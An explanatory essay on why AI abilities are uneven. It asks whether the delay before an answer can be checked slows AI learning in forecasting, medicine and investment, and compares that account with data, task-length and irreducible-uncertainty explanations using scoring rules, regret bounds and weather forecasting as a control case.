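# Does waiting for the answer slow AI? Forecasting, medicine and investment as tests of why AI abilities are uneven

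## What delayed verification is, and what each explanation predicts

Delayed verification means that nobody can tell whether an answer was right until long after it was given. This is true of election forecasts, medical prognoses and investment choices, but not of sums, chess problems or most computer code. AI systems improve at very different rates on different tasks, and one popular explanation is that they improve faster when their attempts can be checked sooner. If so, AI should lag on tasks where the answer comes late. Rival explanations focus on the amount of data, the length of the work or the unpredictability of the world, and they make different predictions for many of the same tasks.

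Researchers call the unevenness of AI abilities "jaggedness". Helen Toner gives an example from 2024 in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025). The best models of the time correctly answered about half the questions in a doctoral-level science test but had trouble telling whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Nobody would have predicted this from how hard the two tasks feel to a person.

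### Three lengths of time

Suppose that on 1 June a forecaster starts estimating the probability that Norway's central bank will cut its policy rate by 30 September. She reads the bank's recent statements, looks up inflation and wage figures, and counts how often the bank has changed its rate in similar circumstances. After three hours she writes down 35%, then waits four months to find out whether the bank made the cut.

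The three hours are the working time. The four months between forecast and outcome are the label lag ("label" is the machine-learning word for the correct answer to a case). The distance into the future is how long after the forecaster's latest information the event happens. Here it is also four months, which is why people tend to treat it and the label lag as one thing.

The lag before a judgment can be checked and the distance it looks ahead can differ completely. A neurologist who judges that a living patient already has Alzheimer's disease may wait years for an autopsy to confirm it, so the lag is long even though the judgment concerns the present. In a backtest, a program answers a settled question, meaning one whose outcome is now known, using only information that was available when the question was asked. If the question was asked in June 2019 about an event four months later, the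 program has to forecast four months ahead, but its answer can be scored immediately.

Real tournaments look much like the Norwegian example. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2024) launched a contest for AI programs that July, with more than 300 yes-or-no questions. Each question stayed open for 24 hours, and all were due to settle by early October. A program therefore had at most a day to answer a question, and almost three months could pass before the outcome was known.

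In discussions of AI, "long-horizon" can mean any of these. The best-known figure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an organisation that measures how much AI systems can do unaided. The figure is the number of hours a task takes a human expert. METR reminds readers that this is not the time the AI spends on the task. It also doesn't measure how long anyone waits for the result.

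### The feedback-loop account

Late answers could slow AI because of how companies now train their models. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a language model makes many attempts at the same problem. A separate program marks each attempt, for instance by running the model's code against a set of tests or comparing its final number with an answer key. Training then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so, before moving to the next problem. The model doesn't need worked solutions, but training can't continue without the marks. Toner credits this method with the rapid progress in mathematics and coding.

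Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), turned the observation into a general claim. Wei, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
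2. Speed: a checker needs only a few seconds for any given solution.
3. Scale: the checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of just passing or failing them.

The Norwegian question meets three of the five criteria. The bank either cuts or doesn't, one announcement is enough to grade a million forecasts, and a scoring rule can rank a forecast of 35% against one of 40%. The question fails most obviously on speed, because a forecast made in June can't be checked until October, even though the check then takes no time. It also fails on noise. A forecaster who says 35% with perfect judgment will look bad whenever the bank cuts, which she expects to happen about one time in three. If AI turned out to be poor at forecasting,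 the cause might therefore be noise rather than delay.

Wei's example of a slow check is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Unlike a forecast of the bank's interest-rate decision, which is a passive prediction that leaves the outcome unchanged, a diet is an intervention that changes the outcome. Only a diet that people actually eat can be tested, and each alternative needs its own participants and years of follow-up. Diets are therefore also hard to test at scale, and the results are probably noisy, so the example is poor evidence for the effect of delay alone.

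Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reaches a similar view from the history of computing in *Verifiability* (2025). He argues that early computers automated what programmers could specify, while neural networks automate what somebody can verify. Verification matters because a network can "practice" a task if the environment is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each one). Karpathy expects mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle to advance quickly while creative and strategic work lags. Delay is not on his list, and a late answer counts against a task only because it reduces the number of attempts. Toner's example of a task without a good reward signal, business strategy, is closer to pure delay because the verdict arrives "years down the line".

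Wei himself points out that people can do some of the checking in advance. A competition problem is easy to mark with an answer key, however long the key took to write. The account can therefore be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, the wait itself is the obstacle, and AI should do worse as the label lag grows. On the loose reading, all that matters is whether a marked answer is available at training time, however old it is, so an archive (a stored record of past cases and their outcomes) could do for forecasting what an answer key does for competition problems. The loose reading is more plausible, but it is harder to tell apart from a theory about data and makes a less risky prediction.

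Both readings also assume that skills transfer poorly from quickly marked problems to slowly marked ones. If they transferred well, delay would hardly matter, because a model could learn to reason on algebra and then forecast interest rates. Karpathy thinks tasks outside the verifiable set must rely on generalisation with "fingers crossed", or on imitation of people. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, offers indirect evidence in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that transfer is weak. AI companies pay a supply chain of firms to build practice environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel reasons that they wouldn't bother if their models generalised well or learned on the job. He also reports, and partly accepts, the reply that teaching common skills once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn them afresh,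 so the spending doesn't prove that transfer fails.

Slow feedback also needs to be distinguished from feedback that is risky to obtain. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the history of self-driving cars with that of AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Both improved through a loop of trying, gathering data and trying again, but the loop took hours for AlphaZero and more than two decades for the cars. Yet the result of braking too late is clear within a second. The cars improved slowly because each attempt was dangerous, which limited how fast developers could scale up from one round to the next. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan extends the point to office work. He says a system can learn to handle odd cases, but often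 only by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this sets the pace. His speed limit combines waiting for results with people's reluctance to be test subjects, so slow progress in a field is evidence about delay only after accounting for that reluctance.

### The data-abundance account

Another explanation is that the supply of data determines what AI can do. Jack Morris, a machine-learning researcher, argued this in an essay that Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025). He counts four breakthroughs behind today's language models and matches each to a source of data that researchers had not used at scale before. The breakthrough in image recognition used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Language models used the text of the web, and chatbots used human ratings of good and bad replies. Reasoning models used "verifiers",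 such as calculators and compilers, that can evaluate what a model writes. He says the underlying mathematics was mostly in place by the 1990s. He also cites a team that spent about a year on an alternative to the standard transformer design and got roughly the same performance from the same data.

The idea predates current models. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* suggested that developing good training sets might bring breakthroughs ten times faster than working on algorithms alone. In a passage Simon Willison quoted on his blog, James Betker of OpenAI wrote that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else".

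For tasks with late answers, "data" can mean either information about the world, such as news reports, statistics, textbooks and company accounts, or past cases with known outcomes. Advocates of the data account rarely say which they mean. The Norwegian question has plenty of background information but surprisingly few past cases, since a central bank that decides eight times a year makes only 160 decisions in two decades, some of them in periods unlike the present. In medicine, the published literature may hold little about a given patient, but a hospital's own files may record what happened to hundreds of thousands of similar ones. A researcher who wants to test the data account has to choose one meaning first, because otherwise any result will fit it.

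Morris's fourth item overlaps with the feedback-loop account. If a verifier is simply another source of data, then every success of quick feedback is also a success of abundant data, and the two accounts agree wherever answers are easy to check. They disagree about a large archive of outcomes that were slow to arrive. Morris's view implies that the archive is as good as any other dataset, however many years it took to accumulate. Wei may well agree. *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, a third party's summary of a talk he gave at Stanford, reports that he too expects faster progress where data are plentiful and where the task is easy for people, with an exception for tasks that have one clear metric, because a system can generate its own data for those. If the summary is accurate, the leading advocate of verification treats it as one driver among several, and the strict reading comes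 from people who have oversimplified his argument.

### The task-horizon account

METR's work supplies an explanation based on task length rather than on marking or data. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, which they called its 50% time horizon. This was around 110 minutes for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

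The calculation is a logistic regression. Write *t* for the time the task takes a person, *h* for the model's horizon and β for a slope. Then, leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions,

log-odds of success = β × log₂(*h*/*t*)

When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR's typical slope is about 0.6, so every doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model should succeed a little under a quarter of the time at a task four times as long as its horizon. One possible reason for the pattern is that longer tasks contain more steps, each of which can go wrong.

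METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If these horizons carried over to other kinds of work, a forecast that takes a person three hours would be well within reach of the best systems, whether the question settled in October or in ten years.

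That "if" is a large assumption, because horizons vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from nine existing benchmarks. Models could handle science questions, contest mathematics and code at lengths of 50 to 200 minutes or more, but their horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A sixteen-hour horizon divided by a hundred is about ten minutes, which would put the Norwegian question out of reach again. In some fields the measure doesn't work at all, and METR advises dropping it wherever length fails to predict difficulty. On one set of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for clips of 30 to 60 minutes. That is a small drop for such an increase in length, although the length of a video is not the time a person needs to answer a question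 about it.

It's doubtful that forecasting meets that condition. A person can spend ten minutes or ten hours on the same question, and the extra hours may improve the forecast very little, so it's not obvious what the "length" of a forecast is.

METR's tasks also allow automatic scoring. METR reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running a scoring program. It also warns that benchmark tasks tend to take few resources to score, which makes them convenient targets for reinforcement learning. The task-horizon evidence therefore comes almost entirely from tasks on which the feedback-loop account also predicts success. It shows how AI performs as tasks get longer while scoring stays quick, but it includes no short tasks with late answers. The account's prediction for those tasks is an extrapolation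 that METR does not make.

### The uncertainty-ceiling account

The remaining explanation is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error due to chance that no amount of skill can remove, and that people already perform close to that limit. They name forecasting and persuasion as two such tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

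Narayanan and Kapoor weaken the prediction somewhat by saying they are unsure how much allowance to make for well-known minor human failings, such as stating probabilities that are too high or too low. So it is unclear whether an AI that beat human teams only by correcting such errors would count against their prediction.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is far more optimistic about what AI will achieve but accepts that ceilings exist. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he observes that even an extremely powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* gives a reason to expect a low ceiling in politics. Governments watch one another and adjust, which keeps changing what is being predicted, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the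 rain.

The dispute is about how far below the ceiling trained people are. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their speed limits on AI progress and their view that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. Readers who side with the reply have little reason to suppose that human teams mark the ceiling on what anyone can know about an election. Nobody can observe that ceiling directly, and the best forecaster so far gives only a lower bound on it. A clear and lasting AI lead over good human teams would refute the claim that those teams are near the ceiling for that kind of question, but AI falling short of them would not count against it, because a ceiling does not guarantee that anyone reaches it.

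Amodei's list of limits on what intelligence can achieve includes separate entries for the speed of the outside world, the need for data and intrinsic complexity. These are close to three of the four accounts. He says that all three are related in biology: experiments on people take years or decades, which is partly why clean data are scarce, and the body is complicated enough to make the data hard to interpret. Most tasks with late answers combine these problems in the same way, so poor AI performance on any one of them would support several accounts at once.

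### What to measure

Raw accuracy cannot distinguish the feedback-loop account from the uncertainty-ceiling account, because both can explain why an AI, like every other forecaster, predicts next week's events better than next year's. The first would attribute the decline to the longer wait for feedback, and the second to the greater role of chance. Comparing the AI with a reference forecaster who faces the same questions with the same information is more useful. If a longer time horizon makes a question harder for both, much of that added difficulty drops out of the comparison.

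To compute a gap one needs a score. The most common for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Metaculus has published a question about how AI bots would place in one of its own forecasting cups. Its professional forecasters put the probability at 0.7%, the bots put it at 81%, and the event happened:

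- Professionals: (0.007 − 1)² = 0.986
- Bots: (0.81 − 1)² = 0.036

If the answer had been no, the professionals would have scored almost exactly 0 and the bots 0.656. We can learn very little about either group from one question, and it takes hundreds to measure the gap between them reliably.

Metaculus also scores bots directly against professionals. For a question that resolves yes, the head-to-head score in its *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot's probability to the professional's. The bots score about +475 on the question above. The margin is so large because a logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes far more than a squared-error score does.

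Two other measures are common in this field. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% occur. Calibration alone is not enough, since someone who gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but helps none of them. AUROC, often used in medicine, is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so a model could halve every risk it reports and keep the same score.

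The result can depend on what the AI is compared with. In forecasting, the natural references are Metaculus's professional forecasters, chosen for their strong records, and superforecasters, who ranked among the most accurate in past tournaments. In medicine, the reference may be a doctor or an established risk formula, and an AI can beat one and lose to the other. In investment, it is usually a market index. For treatment effects, it can be experts' predictions of a trial's result, made before the result comes out.

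The gap between AI and expert scores can also mislead at long range, because it nearly disappears when neither has much skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baseline forecaster who knows only how often such events happen scores 0.25, while experts score 0.15 on questions three months out and an AI scores 0.17. The gap is 0.02, and the AI achieves 80% of the experts' improvement over the baseline. At ten years, the experts might score 0.24 and the AI 0.245. The gap has shrunk to 0.005, which looks like progress, but the AI now achieves only half of a very small improvement. A fair comparison therefore has to report how much the experts improved on the baseline.

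### The predictions, side by side

The table shows what each account implies about how AI compares with a good human or statistical reference. The feedback-loop column uses the strict reading. Narayanan and Kapoor took a position only on geopolitical forecasting and persuasion, so the medical and financial entries in the last column extend their reasoning. The task-horizon column similarly extends METR's.

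| Task and usual label lag | Feedback-loop | Data-abundance | Task-horizon | Uncertainty-ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting public events (weeks to months) | AI trails, by more as the lag grows | World data: AI does well on heavily reported topics. Past cases: only where similar events recur often | AI does well, since a forecast takes hours | AI may draw level with skilled teams but not pass them |
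| Clinical risk (days to years) | AI trails, and by more for five-year risk than for 30-day risk | AI does well where hospitals hold large archives | AI does well, since an assessment takes minutes | Small gains at most over good existing methods |
| Treatment effects (months to years) | AI trails about as far as in clinical risk at the same lag | AI trails, since no record holds the outcome of the treatment a patient did not get | AI does well at weighing evidence, badly at running a trial | Small gains at most where responses vary by chance |
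| Investment (days to years) | AI does better at short holding periods than at long ones | AI does well, since price records go back decades | AI does well, since an analysis takes hours or days | No lasting lead over trained investors |
| Long-range forecasts (years to decades) | AI trails most of all | World data: AI does fairly well. Past cases: AI trails, for lack of comparable cases | AI does as well as on short-range questions | Everyone's skill is slight, and the gaps are small |

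The clinical risk row is useful because the strict feedback-loop account and the data account make opposite predictions there. Outcomes arrive late, but the archives are large. Long-range forecasting is much less informative, because it has both few past cases and a long wait, and the two accounts predict the same result. None of the accounts includes the effect of competition on investment returns. Other investors copy a profitable method and their trades remove the profit, so a good forecast can still earn a mediocre return.

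Two contrasts between tasks test the explanations better than any single row does. The first holds the delay constant and varies the archive, for example by comparing one-year predictions for a common disease, with a million past patients on file, and a rare one, with a few hundred. The strict feedback-loop account predicts similar gaps to the reference for both diseases, while the data account predicts much worse results for the rare one. The second contrast holds the archive constant and varies the delay, for example by using one hospital's records to predict death within 30 days and within five years. Here the data account predicts little change in the gap as the delay grows, while the strict feedback-loop account predicts that the gap will widen.

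Both contrasts are imperfect. Doctors may also know the rare disease less well, which would lower both the AI's performance and the standard it is compared with. A five-year outcome exists only for patients who entered the records at least five years ago, so predictions over different periods use somewhat different records, even at the same hospital.

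## How waiting for an answer affects learning

Suppose an AI system answers 2,000 forecasting questions a day, each about an event 90 days away. It starts on 1 January with no past cases to learn from. The first outcomes arrive on 1 April, and 2,000 more arrive every day after that. By the end of December the system has 550,000 scored forecasts and is waiting for the outcomes of another 180,000. If answers came at once, it would have 730,000 scored forecasts by then.

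That shortfall of 180,000 never grows. In its second year the system receives the full 730,000 outcomes, and after ten years it has 7.12 million instead of 7.3 million, or 2.5% fewer. The delay postpones the start of learning but doesn't lower the rate at which outcomes arrive. Its effect depends on how long the wait is compared with how long the system has been running. If every question took ten years to settle, the same system would have no outcomes to learn from in its first decade.

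A delay also means that the feedback applies to an older forecast. An outcome that arrives on 1 April tests a forecast based on the information the system had on 1 January. If a central bank has appointed a new governor in the meantime, a lesson about how the bank reacts to inflation may already be out of date.

Finally, a delay limits trial and error. With a 90-day wait, a developer who revises a method after each set of results gets through about four rounds a year, no matter how many questions each round contains. Even with half a million outcomes to learn from, the developer has few chances to revise the method. The delay matters less if the developer can test the new method on old questions.

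### Regret, with and without a delay

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out what a delay costs in a much wider class of problems. They measure the cost as regret, which is how far a learner's total reward falls short of what the best fixed strategy would have earned on the same sequence of cases. Leaving aside any background information that comes with each case, the regret after *n* decisions is

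R(*n*) = max over *a* of Σ r_t(*a*) − Σ r_t(*a*_t)

Here r_t(*a*) is the reward that option *a* would have earned at decision *t*, and *a*_t is the option the learner chose. Suppose a forecaster can follow either the bond market or the central bank's own projections. If always following the market would have earned 700 points over a thousand questions and she earned 650, her regret is 50. Regret doesn't count what neither rule could have predicted, so if the better rule barely beats guessing, her regret can be zero even though she forecasts badly.

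The effect of delay depends on how outcomes arise. In a stochastic problem, each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution. A hospital whose patients and treatments stay much the same from year to year comes close to this. In an adversarial problem, outcomes can come in any sequence. The term covers problems with a real opponent, such as a trader who profits from the learner's habits, and problems where conditions keep changing.

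Let G be the largest number of answers outstanding at any one time. For a stochastic problem with a limited set of options, Joulani and colleagues prove that

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δ_i G_i

where Δ_i is how much worse option *i* is than the best option on average, and G_i is the expected largest number of outstanding answers about that option. For an adversarial problem in which f(*n*) is the guarantee without delay, they prove that

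regret with delay ≤ (G + 1) × f(*n* / (G + 1))

The two methods behind these results show why the effects of waiting differ. In the stochastic case, an answer about an option is equally useful whichever day it comes from. The learner can store answers as they arrive and repeat its current choice until it has the next answer it needs. It loses only the extra reward that a better choice would have earned during the wait. In the adversarial case, the method runs several copies of the learner in parallel. Each copy makes one prediction and waits for the answer before making another, so a 90-day wait with one decision a day requires 91 copies, and each copy learns from only one ninety-first of the answers.

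Suppose a learner makes 10,000 daily decisions, waits 90 days for each answer, and would have a regret of at most √10,000, or 100, without the delay. If there are two options and one is worse by 0.1, the delay adds at most 9 in the stochastic case, for a total of at most 109. In the adversarial case, the bound is 91 × √(10,000/91), or about 954. Average regret per decision still falls towards zero in both cases, so the delay doesn't prevent learning. But the adversarial learner needs 91 times as many decisions to guarantee the same average regret as a learner with instant answers.

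Asking more questions each day helps only the stochastic learner, which still gains at 2,000 questions a day because each answer also helps with later questions. For the adversarial learner, the number of outstanding answers grows in proportion to the number of questions. With the same square-root guarantee, the bound on its average regret after *d* days is roughly √(90/*d*), whether it answers one question a day or 2,000. If the world can change completely between June and September, forecasts that settle in September mostly provide information about that month, even if there are a million of them.

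Most real tasks fall between the two extremes. The results are also upper bounds, so they guarantee only that a good method will do no worse than the bound. Joulani and colleagues believe that the contrast between adding and multiplying is correct in general, but they have matching lower bounds only for problems where the learner finds out what every option would have earned. Their stochastic result also assumes that the length of the wait is unrelated to the outcome, which is often untrue of forecasting questions. For example, "Will the bank cut rates by 30 September?" settles as yes on the day of the cut but can settle as no only at the deadline. A system that trains on answers as they arrive therefore sees too many yeses at first. The same happens with medical records, where a death may appear within a week but five-year survival takes five years to establish.

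### Why an archive removes the wait

The learner in these theorems starts with nothing, but developers of real AI systems often have an archive of past questions. If somebody has kept 730,000 questions that settled over the past decade, a computer can forecast and mark them all as fast as it can run, because the answers are already known. A developer can repeat the exercise with a new method the same week, so the limit of four rounds a year no longer applies. Researchers have already trained language models on real settled questions in this way.

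This works only if the archive allows a fair backtest and the past resembles the future closely enough for its lessons to still apply. An archive also can't make the feedback more recent.

Archives work best for passive predictions. Researchers can score a forecast of 40%, 41% or any other number against the result of the 2020 American presidential election, even if the model that made the forecast didn't exist in 2020. Joulani and colleagues call this "full information", meaning that the learner finds out what every possible answer would have earned.

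Running a company is an intervention, so after three years the founders know how their own strategy turned out but not what would have happened if they had charged half as much or entered another country. Learning theorists call this "bandit" feedback, after the slot machine, because a player sees only the payout from the arm she pulled. An archive of ten thousand companies helps less than its size suggests, because it records only one strategy per company, and the managers chose that strategy for reasons that probably also affected the result. The same problem arises when doctors choose treatments.

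Delay therefore hinders learning about interventions much more than learning to make passive predictions. A developer can test a new forecasting method immediately on past elections, but testing a new way to run a company requires somebody to run one that way and wait for the results.

### The case that long tasks slow training

Ajeya Cotra made an influential attempt to estimate the cost of learning from long tasks. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report she wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her formula was

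training computation = F × H × K P^α

F is the computation the model uses per "subjective second", or second of experience at human speed. P is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, and K P^α is the number of learning examples that a model of that size needs. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether one version of the model is better than another.

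Because the horizon H multiplies everything else, the total depends heavily on it. Cotra thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her central estimates for training a model with about the brain's computing power ran from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ arithmetic operations, depending on the horizon. She also considered a smaller case, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour and about three billion parameters, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $200 million, which she gave as the reason nobody had done it.

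She based her argument for long horizons on evolution. People learn new skills far more efficiently than neural networks do in training, and natural selection produced that ability over generations that lasted months or years. A developer trying to train the same ability into a model might need equally long episodes to tell good learners from bad ones.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a more recent case in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compares reinforcement learning (RL) with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Each token slightly corrects the model's guess. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but most tokens are fairly predictable from context, so Ord estimates that each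 one supplies about 3 bits for most of the training period.

In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, the model gets feedback only after it finishes the whole attempt. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used between 12,000 and 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics contest. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, so this is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half need a million tokens or more, so training on them would yield at most a millionth of a bit per token. The result provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, it provides 0.47 bits on average.

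Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that models may fall short of them by different amounts in the two kinds of training. He also notes that partial credit can supply more than one bit per attempt, and that some bits are more useful than others. For example, knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum. He suspects that reinforcement learning will keep producing deep ability in the skills companies choose to train, but with less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came from pre-training.

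Training an AI to run a start-up would combine all these problems. The AI may have to run real companies, each of which takes years and needs money and close supervision. When one fails, nobody can be sure which decisions were to blame or how much was bad luck. A thousand such companies at $1 million each would cost $1 billion and, after three years, produce only a thousand noisy results. Human founders bring skills they learned elsewhere instead of learning this way, although knowing when to use each skill may still take years of practice.

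Cotra's formula and Ord's arithmetic both depend on how much a model computes before it learns the outcome, not on how long it waits. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains "horizon" as the time it takes to learn how much reward an action earned, perhaps one second for a slot machine and ten years for a company. That sounds like the label lag, but Cotra multiplies the horizon, H, by the computation the model uses per second, so only the time when the model is running counts. Ord counts the tokens a model generates. If a system reasons for 10,000 tokens about an interest-rate decision and then shuts down until October, the wait uses no computation. The outcome provides at most one bit per 10,000 tokens whether it arrives tomorrow or in ten years. For a forecast, then, these arguments predict that the computation needed for learning rises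 with the length of the work but not with the length of the wait. A start-up is different because the system has to keep working throughout.

### Why longer tasks have not slowed progress so far

If longer tasks make training so inefficient, progress should have slowed as companies moved from short puzzles to software projects that take hours. It doesn't seem to have slowed, and Dwarkesh Patel offered a prize for the best explanation. Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software and AI, published his answers without competing.

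In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke first suggests that companies are getting far more out of the computing power they have. He thinks the efficiency of complicated software depends less on brilliant ideas than on the number of silly mistakes in it. He repeats a story that the first training run for GPT-4 added up many small values in a number format that was too imprecise. Fixing a few bugs like that could more than make up for the extra computing power that longer tasks need.

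He also doubts that anybody would notice a slowdown, because people can easily see the mistakes of a system less capable than themselves but struggle to rank systems about as capable as they are. This is a fair point about impressions but less persuasive about METR's measurements, which depend on whether a program works and show time horizons growing faster since 2024.

Goedecke's remaining answer is that success at long tasks depends on more than intelligence. Models became much better at finishing complex jobs in late 2025, perhaps because they had more working memory, were more familiar with common tools or were more persistent. In one experiment, researchers asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time. According to Goedecke, the models failed on large stacks because they did not attempt a solution once it was clear that it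 would take hundreds of moves, even though they could have written a program to solve the puzzle. If a lack of persistence was the obstacle, a modest amount of training could remove it, and the amount needed would depend little on the length of the task.

Cotra had anticipated some ways around the problem. Human supervisors can reward actions now that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills, such as applying the rules of arithmetic, carry over from short problems to long ones. The long-range part of a task may also be simple even when the rest is hard. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy. According to an abstract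 of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she had moved her forecasts earlier by 2022, partly because short-horizon training might be enough.

Rapid growth in computing power and efficiency also supplied much of the extra computation that longer horizons require. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back from 2026 on Cotra's report, whose central forecast was the 2050s. Her assumptions and those of a later version of her model implied that effective computation, which combines more hardware with better methods, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, mostly because methods improved much faster than she had expected. Offsetting a thousandfold increase in the horizon would take about five and a half years at the slower rate, but takes under three at the faster one.

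Late answers could still slow learning, because the long tasks on which AI has improved most are usually quick to check once the work is finished. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that models' 50% time horizon on easily checked software engineering tasks now seems to be around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of only about four. This fits the feedback-loop account well. But these tasks, like METR's, combine long work with quick checks, so the absence of a slowdown is good evidence that long work doesn't stop training, but very little evidence about long waits.

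### Counting independent outcomes

For many slow tasks, a shortage of outcomes is a bigger obstacle than the wait. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and one has a Brier score that is better by 0.02. The difference between their scores varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.2. To separate the true difference from zero at the usual 95% level takes about

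*n* = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 384 questions

The figure of 384 questions is a minimum, because a test of that size would still miss a true difference of 0.02 about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 784 questions. The same calculation applies when a developer tests whether a change has improved a forecasting system.

A central bank that sets interest rates eight times a year would take 48 years to supply 384 outcomes, even if each forecast settled within weeks. A collection of 384 unrelated questions that all settle in ten years would take ten years. The imaginary system at the start of this section would have that many within five hours of its first answers, provided the questions were independent.

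The questions probably wouldn't be independent. Two thousand questions might concern only twenty subjects, and a single recession could settle a hundred questions the same way. To estimate the equivalent number of independent questions, a standard formula from survey statistics divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per subject and ρ is the correlation between questions on the same subject. With a hundred questions per subject and a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,000 questions are equivalent to about 183 independent ones.

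A long wait can also reduce the supply of independent data, even when answers still arrive every day. Somebody who forecasts the same share index every day for ten years will collect thousands of outcomes. If each forecast looks one month ahead, the decade contains 120 separate months. If each looks one year ahead, it contains only ten separate years, and forecasts made on neighbouring days are scored on almost the same events. Data from more years or more countries would help, but more computing power would not. If an AI does worse at longer range in such a setting, the cause may be a shortage of independent cases, so the result supports the data account as much as the feedback-loop account.

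### Weather forecasting as a control case

Weather forecasting involves waiting for the answer but has almost none of the other difficulties. A forecast for next Tuesday can be checked next Tuesday, the forecast doesn't affect the weather, and meteorologists have detailed global records going back decades. Forty years of records contain nearly a thousand separate fifteen-day periods, each with measurements from all over the world. If waiting were enough to hold AI back, weather forecasting should show at least a slight effect as forecasts reach further ahead.

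Google DeepMind trained its GenCast model on global weather records from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on weather from 2019. It compared GenCast with the main physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs many simulations of the atmosphere from slightly different starting points. The results, which *Nature* published in December 2024, covered 1,320 combinations of weather variable and forecast range up to fifteen days. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of them, and on 99.8% of those beyond 36 hours. The European Centre put its own AI model into regular service alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures.

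GenCast was trained on archived weather data, so every outcome was already available. Its lead over the physics-based system also held up at longer range, contrary to the strict feedback-loop account, although fifteen days is a weak test of what happens over months or years. The result is also a reason to be careful about assuming that predictions in a field can't improve. Weather is chaotic and the European ensemble was the product of decades of expert work, but better forecasts were still possible.

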